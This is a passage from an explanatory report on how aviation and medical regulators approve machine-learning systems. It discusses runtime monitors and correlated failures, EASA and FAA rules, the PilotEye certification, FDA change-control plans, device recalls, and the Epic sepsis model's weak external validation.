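The monitor also has drawbacks. The aircraft can land only when both the camera and the satellite signal are working. At an airline with 1,000 landings a day, a monitor that triggers wrongly once in 1,000 landings would cause one needless climb a day on average, and each climb carries some risk. Raising the limit would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then catch real errors later. Because a monitor can take control, its own failures can also be dangerous. MCAS was also a fairly simple function that could move the aircraft's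 controls, and it acted on data from a single faulty sensor.

### When the monitor and the network fail together

Assuming the recovery program works, the danger comes from landings in which the network fails and the monitor misses it:

**P(hazard) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network has failed)**

Suppose the network fails dangerously on one landing in 10,000. Engineers add random errors to its outputs in simulation, and the monitor misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected dangerous failure in ten million landings.

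The second probability must refer to the network's actual failures, which may differ from those the engineers simulated. If the annotators marked the start of the pavement instead of the painted landing line, and the engineers programmed the monitor to expect the same, the network and the monitor will agree while the aircraft lands short. If one in five of the network's failures comes from such a shared mistake, the monitor misses at least 20% of them. The hazard then occurs about once in 50,000 landings, 200 times as often as the simulation suggested.

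Measuring the monitor's true miss rate is slow. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that it misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 real network failures, with the monitor catching every one. If the network fails once per 10,000 landings, collecting that many failures would take 30 million landings. Butler and Finelli gave a similar warning about separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true rate could be once in ten million hours, and testers who ran both programs for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure.

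Designers therefore have to argue from how the monitor works that its failures are independent of the model's. For a monitor based on satellite positions, they have a good argument that fog and glare won't disrupt it, because these affect only the camera. The argument is much weaker for a second network that uses the same camera.

Some monitors check the network's inputs instead of its answers, and reject pictures unlike those in its training data. EASA suggests testing whether such a detector accepts a set of pictures from inside the intended conditions and rejects a set from outside them. This test takes little work because nobody needs to mark the runways in the pictures. But whoever chooses the outside pictures will tend to pick the kinds of unusual picture that the team has already thought of. The network can also give a wrong answer on a picture that looks familiar enough for the detector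 to accept.

### Where no simple fallback exists

Abandoning a landing is a good fallback because the sky above a runway is normally clear, but once the aircraft is on the ground and braking, it may no longer have room to take off again. A self-driving car can stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or inside a tunnel creates a new danger. In collision avoidance, flying straight on may cause the accident, so the fallback has to be another collision-avoidance system.

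Designers often make a person the fallback. Safety can then depend heavily on how quickly that person responds, as it did when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. A pilot who has watched the network land the aircraft correctly a thousand times may take longer to respond than the monitor's limit allows.

In medicine, a simple program can monitor some learned systems but not others. When learned software sets the dose from an insulin pump, a conventional program can cap the dose and can switch to a fixed rate that a doctor chose. That limits the harm for a while, although the fixed rate may be wrong after a large meal. If a network misses a tumour on a scan, no simple program can detect the error, because it would have to find the tumour itself. The fallback is a radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the network's answer, and a hospital that does this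 for every scan saves no reading time by using the network.

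## How do aviation authorities approve learned systems?

Aviation authorities have so far kept learned systems away from functions where a failure could destroy an aircraft. EASA will at first accept learned components only at assurance level C or below, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, and the FAA wants to begin with functions such as level D advice to pilots. A network that steers an airliner onto the runway therefore cannot be approved for now. A network that only outlines the runway on a cockpit screen in good visibility, while the pilots land the aircraft themselves, might be acceptable.

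Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its general rules for learned systems, so both rely on their existing procedures for novel technology. EASA can write a special condition, an extra requirement for a product with features that the normal rules do not cover. The FAA uses issue papers, in which it describes a technical problem and records how the maker will show compliance.

### From requirements to the flight computer

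EASA's approach, called learning assurance, extends development assurance to data and training. The finished system must meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data. EASA worked on the idea in joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera systems for aircraft. The first project produced a report in March 2020.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. The first V runs from the network's requirements down to training and back up to a verified model. The second covers converting that model for the flight computer and testing it there. For the runway display, the steps would be roughly these:

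1. The maker lists who will use the display and for what, writes its requirements, and defines an operational domain for the whole system, such as daylight landings on paved runways. The network gets its own, more detailed operational design domain, which adds things like blur and the size of the runway in the picture. Engineers trace the detailed conditions back to the broader ones, and safety assessors check that the requirements cover the hazards.
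2. The maker writes requirements for the data, collects and labels pictures, and divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing. Reviewers look for wrong labels and for conditions with too few pictures.
3. Engineers choose the network's design, train it, and record the software and hardware they used. If the maker wants to argue that its training software reliably produces safe networks, it has to qualify that software. EASA prefers makers to rely on the training software as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen network.
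4. Testers measure the trained network's performance on the test set and check that small disturbances do not upset it. They also state a limit on how much worse it may do on new pictures.
5. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. They document each change and show that none of them made the network worse. DO-178C applies to the resulting software as usual.
6. Testers check the converted network again on the flight computer, and then as part of the complete display. If the maker later changes the computer, it has to work out which of these checks to repeat.

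The process also includes an independent check that the maker managed its data properly. As in conventional avionics, the maker's own staff do most of the checking at every step, and the authority audits samples of their work.

Sampling works less well for data than for trace links. If 2% of the runway markings are wrong, an auditor who looks at 200 random pictures has a 98% chance of seeing at least one bad marking. But if none of the 200 pictures shows snow, the auditor cannot tell whether the data lack snow altogether, because even if one picture in 200 in the full data set showed snow, 37% of such samples would contain none. To find out what is missing, the auditor needs counts for the whole data set, and the maker can count only the conditions it thought to list. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA suggested that they ask what they can review directly and what may need independent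 assessment.

As with DO-178C, nobody has measured how much meeting the objectives of learning assurance reduces failures, but software approved under DO-178C has flown safely for decades. Developers also get less help than they do with DO-178C. EASA tells them what to achieve but, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out, offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network.

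### What EASA proposed in 2025 and 2026

EASA grades AI systems by how much they decide for themselves.

| AI level | Role of the AI | Runway example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Records how worn the runway markings look |
| 1 | Helps a person perceive or decide | Outlines the runway on a screen |
| 2 | Decides or acts while a person oversees it | Steers towards the runway while the pilot watches |
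| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft with no pilot on board |

These AI levels are separate from assurance levels, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A display that only outlines the runway is at AI level 1, but it could still need assurance level A if pilots had to rely on it in thick fog.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, from March 2024, covered AI levels 1 and 2. It focused on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, as the runway network does. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds level 3. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

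*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, describes a further proposal that an independent "operational oversight system" could replace the person who watches the AI at level 3. This system would be a runtime monitor, so the maker would have to show that it does not fail in the same situations as the AI it oversees.

The other proposal is a credit for "net safety benefit". If a maker shows that its AI makes flying safer overall, it could develop the AI to an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure could be catastrophic. There is a good case for this, because a device that spots gliders pilots would have missed can save lives, and expensive certification may keep it out of small aircraft. But the maker has to estimate the benefit before the product enters service, and the lower level removes some of the checks that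 might have shown the estimate was wrong. Makers could reduce this risk by first running the system in "shadow operations", which gather data from real operations.

Concept papers are not binding. The binding rules will come from a separate process, which EASA began on 10 November 2025 with a proposal called NPA 2025-07. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers AI levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them or issued the second proposal.

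EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function could be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Manufacturers could retrain a system on the ground and release the new version through a controlled process. They would also have to monitor systems in service for declining performance.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the proposal may allow too much. It warned against any rules that might give AI even limited authority in safety-critical operations. Its position would exclude much of level 2. It also said that regulators should hold AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems, and that systems are unsuitable if nobody can follow how they make decisions.

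If "the same standards" means the same kind of evidence, a large neural network cannot meet them, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. EASA holds that different evidence can give equivalent confidence. The association's objection is strongest for critical functions, where EASA has not yet said what evidence would be enough. EASA's position is reasonable for a display that pilots can check by looking out of the window.

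### A draft standard that stops at level C

Europe's avionics standards body EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee is writing a standard for learned systems, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American authorities both accept it, manufacturers could use the same standard to seek approval from each, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software.

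*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes what the first edition of the standard would cover. The maker has to train the model on examples with known answers and freeze it before use. The usual hazard assessment still comes first, and the maker cannot use the standard if the assessment gives an assurance level above C. The draft treats the model and the processing of its data as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. This lets engineers fit the unit into a conventional system without changing the standards for the rest of the aircraft.

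The first edition leaves out human factors and information security. Leaving out human factors is a serious omission for a system that advises pilots, because a correct warning doesn't help if the crew misreads it or has learned to ignore it. The committee is preparing separate reports on both.

The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It describes the limit at level C as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. The time needed for testing also suggests a boundary between levels C and B. A maker testing 100 units could support the failure rate for level C in months but would need decades for level B. Above level C, the maker would therefore have to rely much more on evidence about how it built the model, and nobody knows how much that evidence is worth.

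The standard is also late. SAE members submitted about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In autumn 2026, the committee's page on the EUROCAE site, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The target for the supporting information and worked examples was June 2027, so the first manufacturers to use the standard may not have them.

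### Should the rules or the applications come first?

EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves the first systems. This tells manufacturers what evidence they will need before they spend years on a product, and helps EASA treat applicants consistently. EASA also has less choice than the FAA, because the AI Act requires it to bring the Act's provisions into aviation rules. EASA worries that ED-324 will arrive too late to support those rules.

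The FAA prefers to learn from particular products. Its 2024 roadmap advises makers to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, to start with less critical functions, and to gain experience in areas such as drones and cargo flights. A general rule written before anyone has certified a learned system could require useless evidence or omit evidence that matters. An industry representative quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said the FAA wants companies to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification".

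The FAA therefore has a different concern about the draft standard, which it thinks pays too much attention to how the maker developed the model and too little to the model that will fly. A team can follow a good process and still produce a bad network. The FAA wants makers to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them, covering these points:

- how closely its answers match the reference data
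- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- how large an error to expect on new inputs, and how confident the maker is in that estimate
- how much a small change in the input changes the answer
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The committee replies that its draft does cover performance. The draft requires system-level targets for the model and treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or not. EASA also asks for tests of the finished model. Both authorities would therefore want much of the same evidence for the runway display, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give its development records.

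The FAA's view is persuasive for levels C and D, where a maker can test the finished model well enough to support the allowed failure rate. It is less helpful for levels A and B, where no practical amount of testing would be enough. Process records do not obviously solve that problem either. DO-178C's methods let people find mistakes by reading the requirements and code, while records of a model's training mainly show that the team handled its data carefully.

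Both approaches also depend on knowledge that applicants have and authorities lack. The FAA has to learn from the companies it is judging, which went badly with MCAS when Boeing's account of the system was incomplete. EASA developed learning assurance with Daedalean, which then became one of the first companies to apply for approval of a learned system. The expertise would be hard to find elsewhere, and EASA and Daedalean published their reports, so others can criticise them. But when an applicant helps to devise the criteria, the authority may overlook the same problems the applicant does.

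Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that if the two authorities do not agree, makers may have to certify the same product twice, at a cost that could keep learned systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint trial projects and want the authorities to accept more of each other's findings. This would save their employers money, but a second authority working on the same project might also notice something the first missed.

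### Recommended Cruise Level

The FAA's best-documented early case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. A conventional program can calculate this, but it takes a lot of computation, so Collins used a small neural network that needs less. The function is at level D because it only gives advice, and Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial.

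Collins began with a paper for the FAA that described three things:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two then agreed how this evidence could show compliance, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper applies to equipment under several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network, even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

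This was an easy case because the conventional calculation can supply correct answers to compare with the network's, so nobody has to label examples by hand, and engineers can generate as many test cases as they like. If they compared the two on ten million random cases and found no unacceptable errors, they could say with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one case in 3.3 million, provided the test cases resemble real flights. No conventional calculation exists for the runway display, and every test picture requires a camera, an aircraft, and a person or program to mark the runway.

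A mistake would also do little harm. A poor suggestion wastes fuel, but the pilots can reject it. They normally need permission from air traffic control to change altitude, so a controller could object too.

Level D also does not require some of the evidence that is hardest to provide for networks, such as structural coverage, which DO-178C requires only at level C and above. The agreement therefore shows that a learned system can satisfy the FAA where the authority mainly looks at requirements and test results, but the parties did not have to decide what should replace readable code.

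Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that the project showed new machine-learning methods can be certified under existing processes. One of the three researchers works for Collins. Their conclusion goes a little too far, because an approved issue paper is an agreement about what evidence to produce. The maker still has to produce that evidence for an actual product, and the FAA has to accept it.

### PilotEye and the first approvals

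A product can take a long time to certify even after the method is agreed, as with PilotEye, which Daedalean began developing with the US avionics maker Avidyne. PilotEye uses a camera and neural networks to spot other aircraft, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot. It is particularly useful for spotting objects that do not broadcast their position, such as some gliders. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that Daedalean wants to certify PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, to level C. The FAA and EASA are assessing the technology at the same time and following each other's work.

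This is much harder than recommending an altitude, because no existing program can identify what is in each picture and a distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels. Daedalean has had to film over varied landscapes in Europe and the United States, from deserts to mountains. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said the company checks the trained system on a separate data set and then locks it. He also said both authorities had given the company guidance on certifying the system.

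The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean applied in December 2021, and its published plan gave a date of 2023. The plan also had the company moving to level B in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency, although EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 for PilotEye, and in August 2025 Gouverneur was aiming for the end of that year. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* says EASA's AI programme manager mentioned early 2026 as a possible date for an AI-based traffic detection system, without naming PilotEye.

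According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, PilotEye had passed two of the four usual audits when the third began in summer 2025. The third audit covers verification, in which the maker must show that its tests are adequate for a system whose code contains no description of what an aircraft looks like. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced PilotEye's certification since.

Conventional projects also run years late, as the 737 MAX 7 did, so the delay does not mean that the technology has failed. Daedalean's priorities may also have changed now that the Dutch drone maker Destinus has bought it. Aerospace Testing International reports that Daedalean will continue its civil work while Destinus uses the purchase to speed up military applications, including navigation without satellites and cruise missile seekers.

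Brazil seems to have gone further than the FAA or EASA. On 29 December 2025, its aviation authority, Anac (2025), announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks and machine learning. Anac issued it when approving an onboard system developed for an Embraer aircraft. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected Europe's first approvals to be for systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by traffic detection.

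Other authorities normally have to validate an approval like Anac's before they certify the same equipment. For conventional software, they can rely on a shared understanding of DO-178C. Until ED-324 is published and accepted, each authority has to decide for itself whether the evidence for a learned system is good enough.

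## How do medical regulators approve learned devices, and how have the devices performed?

Aviation authorities have approved hardly any learned functions, but the FDA has authorised AI-enabled medical devices since 1995. The first was a program that looks for abnormal cells in smear tests. By September 2026, the FDA's public list of such devices had 1,614 entries, 163 more than a year earlier (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

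| Route | Entries | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k), by comparison with an older device | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo, for new types of device with low or moderate risk | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA authorised 18 learned devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the entries on its list of these devices are for radiology.

The list gives only a rough count of devices. The FDA compiles it by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, and warns that it is not comprehensive. A device can also appear more than once, because a maker often needs a new authorisation for a new version. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), a software vendor's guide, cites a study in which 1,016 authorisations covered 736 different devices. At the same ratio, 1,614 entries would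 represent about 1,170 devices.

### Why are there so many?

Most of these devices give their output to a clinician, who can reject it. For example, a program that marks a possible tumour on a scan doesn't treat the patient, and the radiologist can look at the same scan.

The performance of these devices is also much easier to measure. Suppose a maker collects 300 scans from patients with confirmed lung cancer, and its software finds the tumour in 270 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, is 90%, give or take 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare with radiologists, who also miss some tumours. Nobody expects the software to fail only once in a billion scans, so the maker does not need the impossibly long tests that a flight-control computer would.

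Once the FDA has authorised one device, the 510(k) route makes it easier for makers to get similar devices approved. In 2018, the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. No doctor has to review the photographs, so the maker could not rely on a clinician to catch mistakes. The maker tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, where it found about 87% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. Makers of similar systems could then compare their products with IDx-DR.

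### A draft that is still a draft

The FDA's most detailed advice on what evidence to submit for a learned device is a draft guidance from January 2025. It was not yet final on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. A year earlier, the FDA had put it on its second-tier list, for documents it would publish if it had the resources.

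The draft recommends that makers test a device on data representing the patients it is meant for, and suggests that data from at least three US clinical sites in different regions may be appropriate. The maker should concentrate on the model's own accuracy if the device works largely by itself, but the combined performance of model and clinician matters more if a clinician uses its output. The maker should also have a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

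Testing at three sites is a modest safeguard. Using hospitals that supplied no training data is like testing a runway-detection network at new airports, but three university hospitals with the same brand of scanner could still have the same gap in their data. Trade groups have raised the opposite concern, that rigid requirements would burden makers of low-risk devices, and at least one wanted a second draft.

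Reviewers can already ask for much of this evidence. Michelle Tarver of the FDA's device centre told a conference that makers must train their algorithms on data reflecting the intended patients, and should validate them on those patients too, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. But until the guidance is final, makers are less certain how much evidence will satisfy a reviewer.

### Permission to retrain

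A maker can often improve a learned device by retraining it on more data. But the maker must normally submit a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety, which discourages frequent improvements. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise some future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the device and the plan together.

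The 2024 edition of the guidance gives a hypothetical example, which the reissued edition keeps. A monitor in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a model detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms, so its plan might work like this:

1. **Permitted change:** the maker may retrain the model on more data from the same kinds of patient and signal.
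2. **Data:** it collects new recordings and keeps those for testing away from the people who train the model.
3. **Test:** it compares the retrained model with both the original and the latest version.
4. **Acceptance limits:** the false-alarm rate must be significantly lower, and the sensitivity may be no more than a stated margin below that of the original.
5. **Failure:** if the model misses either limit, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
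6. **Release:** if the model passes, the maker updates the instructions, tells users what has changed and keeps monitoring the device.

The guidance lets the maker choose the numbers. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of real episodes and the allowed drop is two percentage points. The maker then has to show that the new model's sensitivity is above 88%. If the new model detects 900 of 1,000 test episodes, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 points, which puts the lower bound at 88.1%, and the model passes. If it detects 180 of 200, its measured sensitivity is also 90%, but the margin of error is 4.2 points, which puts the lower bound at 85.8%, and it fails. The test therefore rightly stops a maker with too little data from releasing the update.

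Comparing each update with the original also prevents small declines from adding up. If each version only had to be within two percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

A change needs no new application only if the plan lists it and the maker follows the plan exactly. The FDA's examples show how narrow this permission is:

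| Change | New application? |
| --- | --- |
| The retrained patient monitor meets both acceptance limits | No |
| The maker finds that the monitor can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this | Yes, because the plan contained no test of predictions |
| Software that analyses skin lesions runs on another phone whose camera meets the plan's specification | No |
| The same software gives its results to patients instead of doctors | Yes |
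| The maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but judges the results against a different reference standard | Yes |

A plan can let the software install changes automatically or adapt differently to each hospital, but the FDA advises makers to discuss such plans with it first.

This is a sensible way to regulate retraining, because the maker has to fix the pass mark before it knows the result. But although the FDA approves the test in advance, the maker runs it and decides whether the model passed, and nobody outside the company has to check each result before the update reaches patients. The guidance allows a second attempt if the maker's investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable after a broken sensor, but it gives the maker some room to explain away a bad result. FDA inspectors can examine the records later,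 but when the maker next applies, the agency does not intend to review again whether earlier updates under the plan were adequate.

A maker that chooses a device with a change plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A later version can serve as a predicate once the FDA has cleared it separately.

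Few makers use these plans so far. About one in ten new AI clearances had one in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Devices that write their own answers

These plans suit a model with one task and a measurable error rate. They suit generative AI less well because a chatbot can answer almost any question and may word its answer differently each time. Mesko reports that the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI by September 2026.

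On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's discussion paper suggests grading these devices by how much their output matters clinically and how independently they operate. The paper also suggests a possible "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, in which a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have to show competence in clinical use.

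The comparison with doctors is weak in one respect. A dangerous flaw in a model is present at every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's dangerous misconception affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice that they would have acted differently.

In the discussion paper, which sets no policy, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). That would help useful devices reach patients sooner, but it would work only if the monitoring could detect harm quickly.

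### Two sets of rules in Europe

In the EU, learned software falls under the same Medical Device Regulation as other medical software. Germany's notified bodies say in their questionnaire on AI that they can assess a model whose weights are fixed. They consider a device that keeps learning in use certifiable only if the maker can keep it within validated limits. EASA has taken a similar position for aircraft.

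The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A learned medical device is high-risk if existing rules require a notified body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software. Its maker will have to show that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep automatic logs, and design the device so that people can oversee it. The maker will also have to help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. As part of its usual assessment, the notified body is to check that the maker has met these duties, so the maker should not need a second certificate.

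The Act also has an equivalent of the FDA's change plans. The maker of a learning system can change the system without a new assessment under the Act if the maker specified the changes at the first assessment and the notified body assessed them then.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The second date is a year later than originally planned.

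In December 2025, as part of a revision of the medical-device rules, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead write equivalent requirements into the medical-device rules. Civil aviation already has this arrangement.

Device makers have complained that two overlapping laws create duplicate paperwork, and a single set of rules would be easier for notified bodies to apply. But the AI Act's requirements on data and oversight could disappear before anything replaces them. These requirements cover some of the weaknesses that researchers have found in the evidence for American devices.

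### What evidence did the devices have?

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The sample included every device on the FDA's list up to August 2024, and 664 of them were pure software, according to RAPS (2025). The summaries for 505 devices (56%) reported a clinical performance study, while those for 218 (24%) stated that the maker had done none.

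Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective study, which follows patients from the start instead of using old records. Only 12 had a randomised trial. Fewer than a third of the 505 had separate results for men and women, so readers usually could not tell whether a device worked equally well for both.

A maker may have tested its device even if the public summary describes no study. The FDA's reviewers see much more than the agency publishes, and software that only measures the size of an organ may not need a clinical study. But a hospital choosing between two products has to rely largely on public information.

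In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for evidence that devices authorised by the FDA by 5 December 2025 help patients. Lunde linked 34 of them, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

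The count of three is probably too low, because searches of registries and journals can miss trials that used a different product name or ran long after clearance. The count also sets a high standard, since few conventional scanners have been tested in a trial that counted deaths, and doctors can reasonably infer that a sharper picture will help them.

That inference is weaker for software that finds disease. A program may find more tumours, but some might never have harmed the patient. It may also save a radiologist time on easy scans without changing any diagnosis. Accuracy on stored scans cannot show whether either is happening, so the makers of the most consequential devices should have to run trials in real clinics, before or soon after approval. Lunde's paper recommends such trials for all devices in the FDA's two higher-risk classes, which seems excessive for a program that only adjusts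 image quality.

### Recalls in the first year

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025, JAMA Health Forum) found that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA by November 2024 (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were a wrong diagnosis or measurement (109 recalls) and a delay or loss of function (44).

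About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Reuters reported that this is roughly twice the rate for all devices that go through a similar FDA process. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that soon became obvious in use.

Most recalled devices had no published clinical validation, but many devices that were never recalled had none either, so the study can't establish that better validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early, but large companies also tend to have more devices in use and more staff to collect complaints.

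A recall also doesn't show that the learned part was at fault. Many of the devices are scanners or monitors in which the model is one of many components, and some of the recalls concerned physical or chemical hazards.

The same problem affects reports of injuries. In February 2026, Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI to it in 2021. In about the three years before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, which described injuries to at least ten people. In some of these cases, surgeons allegedly punctured the base of a patient's skull or damaged an artery after the system showed their instruments in the wrong place. Two patients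 who had strokes sued.

Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters there was no credible evidence linking TruDi or its AI to any injury. It said the reports showed only that surgeons had been using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters also found reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms and that Samsung Medison's prenatal ultrasound software had mislabelled parts of the fetus. Medtronic said it had reviewed the reports and found one missed event, which harmed nobody. Samsung Medison said the report about its software did not indicate a safety issue.

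The rise from eight reports to 100 justifies an investigation but can't show what the AI did. Nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, so the reports don't give an injury rate. People may also report more problems with a product after hearing about others. To find out what happened, investigators would need logs of where TruDi indicated the instrument was and where the instrument really was. Aviation investigators normally have such data from flight recorders, but the FDA often has only a short description from the maker.

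### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

The best-known failure of a learned clinical tool involved software that the FDA had never authorised. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of the model.

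*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

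The model was even less useful as a second check on doctors, who had already recognised many of the 843 cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

The Michigan researchers found that the model had an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

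In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason such models can look better than they are. When they counted the Epic model's predictions from the whole hospital stay, it ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, this fell to 62%. For predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

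Doctors order a blood culture because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by picking up signs of that suspicion in the patient's record. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, since a checker that relies on the doctor's suspicion will tend to miss the same patients the doctor misses. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this, so the tester also has to find out what the clinician already knew when the alert sounded.

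Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. That September, the FDA published guidance under which software that predicts sepsis would generally count as a medical device. In April 2024, the agency authorised the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

The FDA has since relaxed part of that guidance. The 2022 version treated the urgency of a clinician's decision and the risk of overreliance as reasons to regulate decision-support software. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), a January 2026 revision removed the discussion of both, giving makers more ways to sell such software without FDA review. The change is hard to justify, because clinicians with little time to decide are least able to check the software's advice.

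### Does the clinician catch the mistakes?

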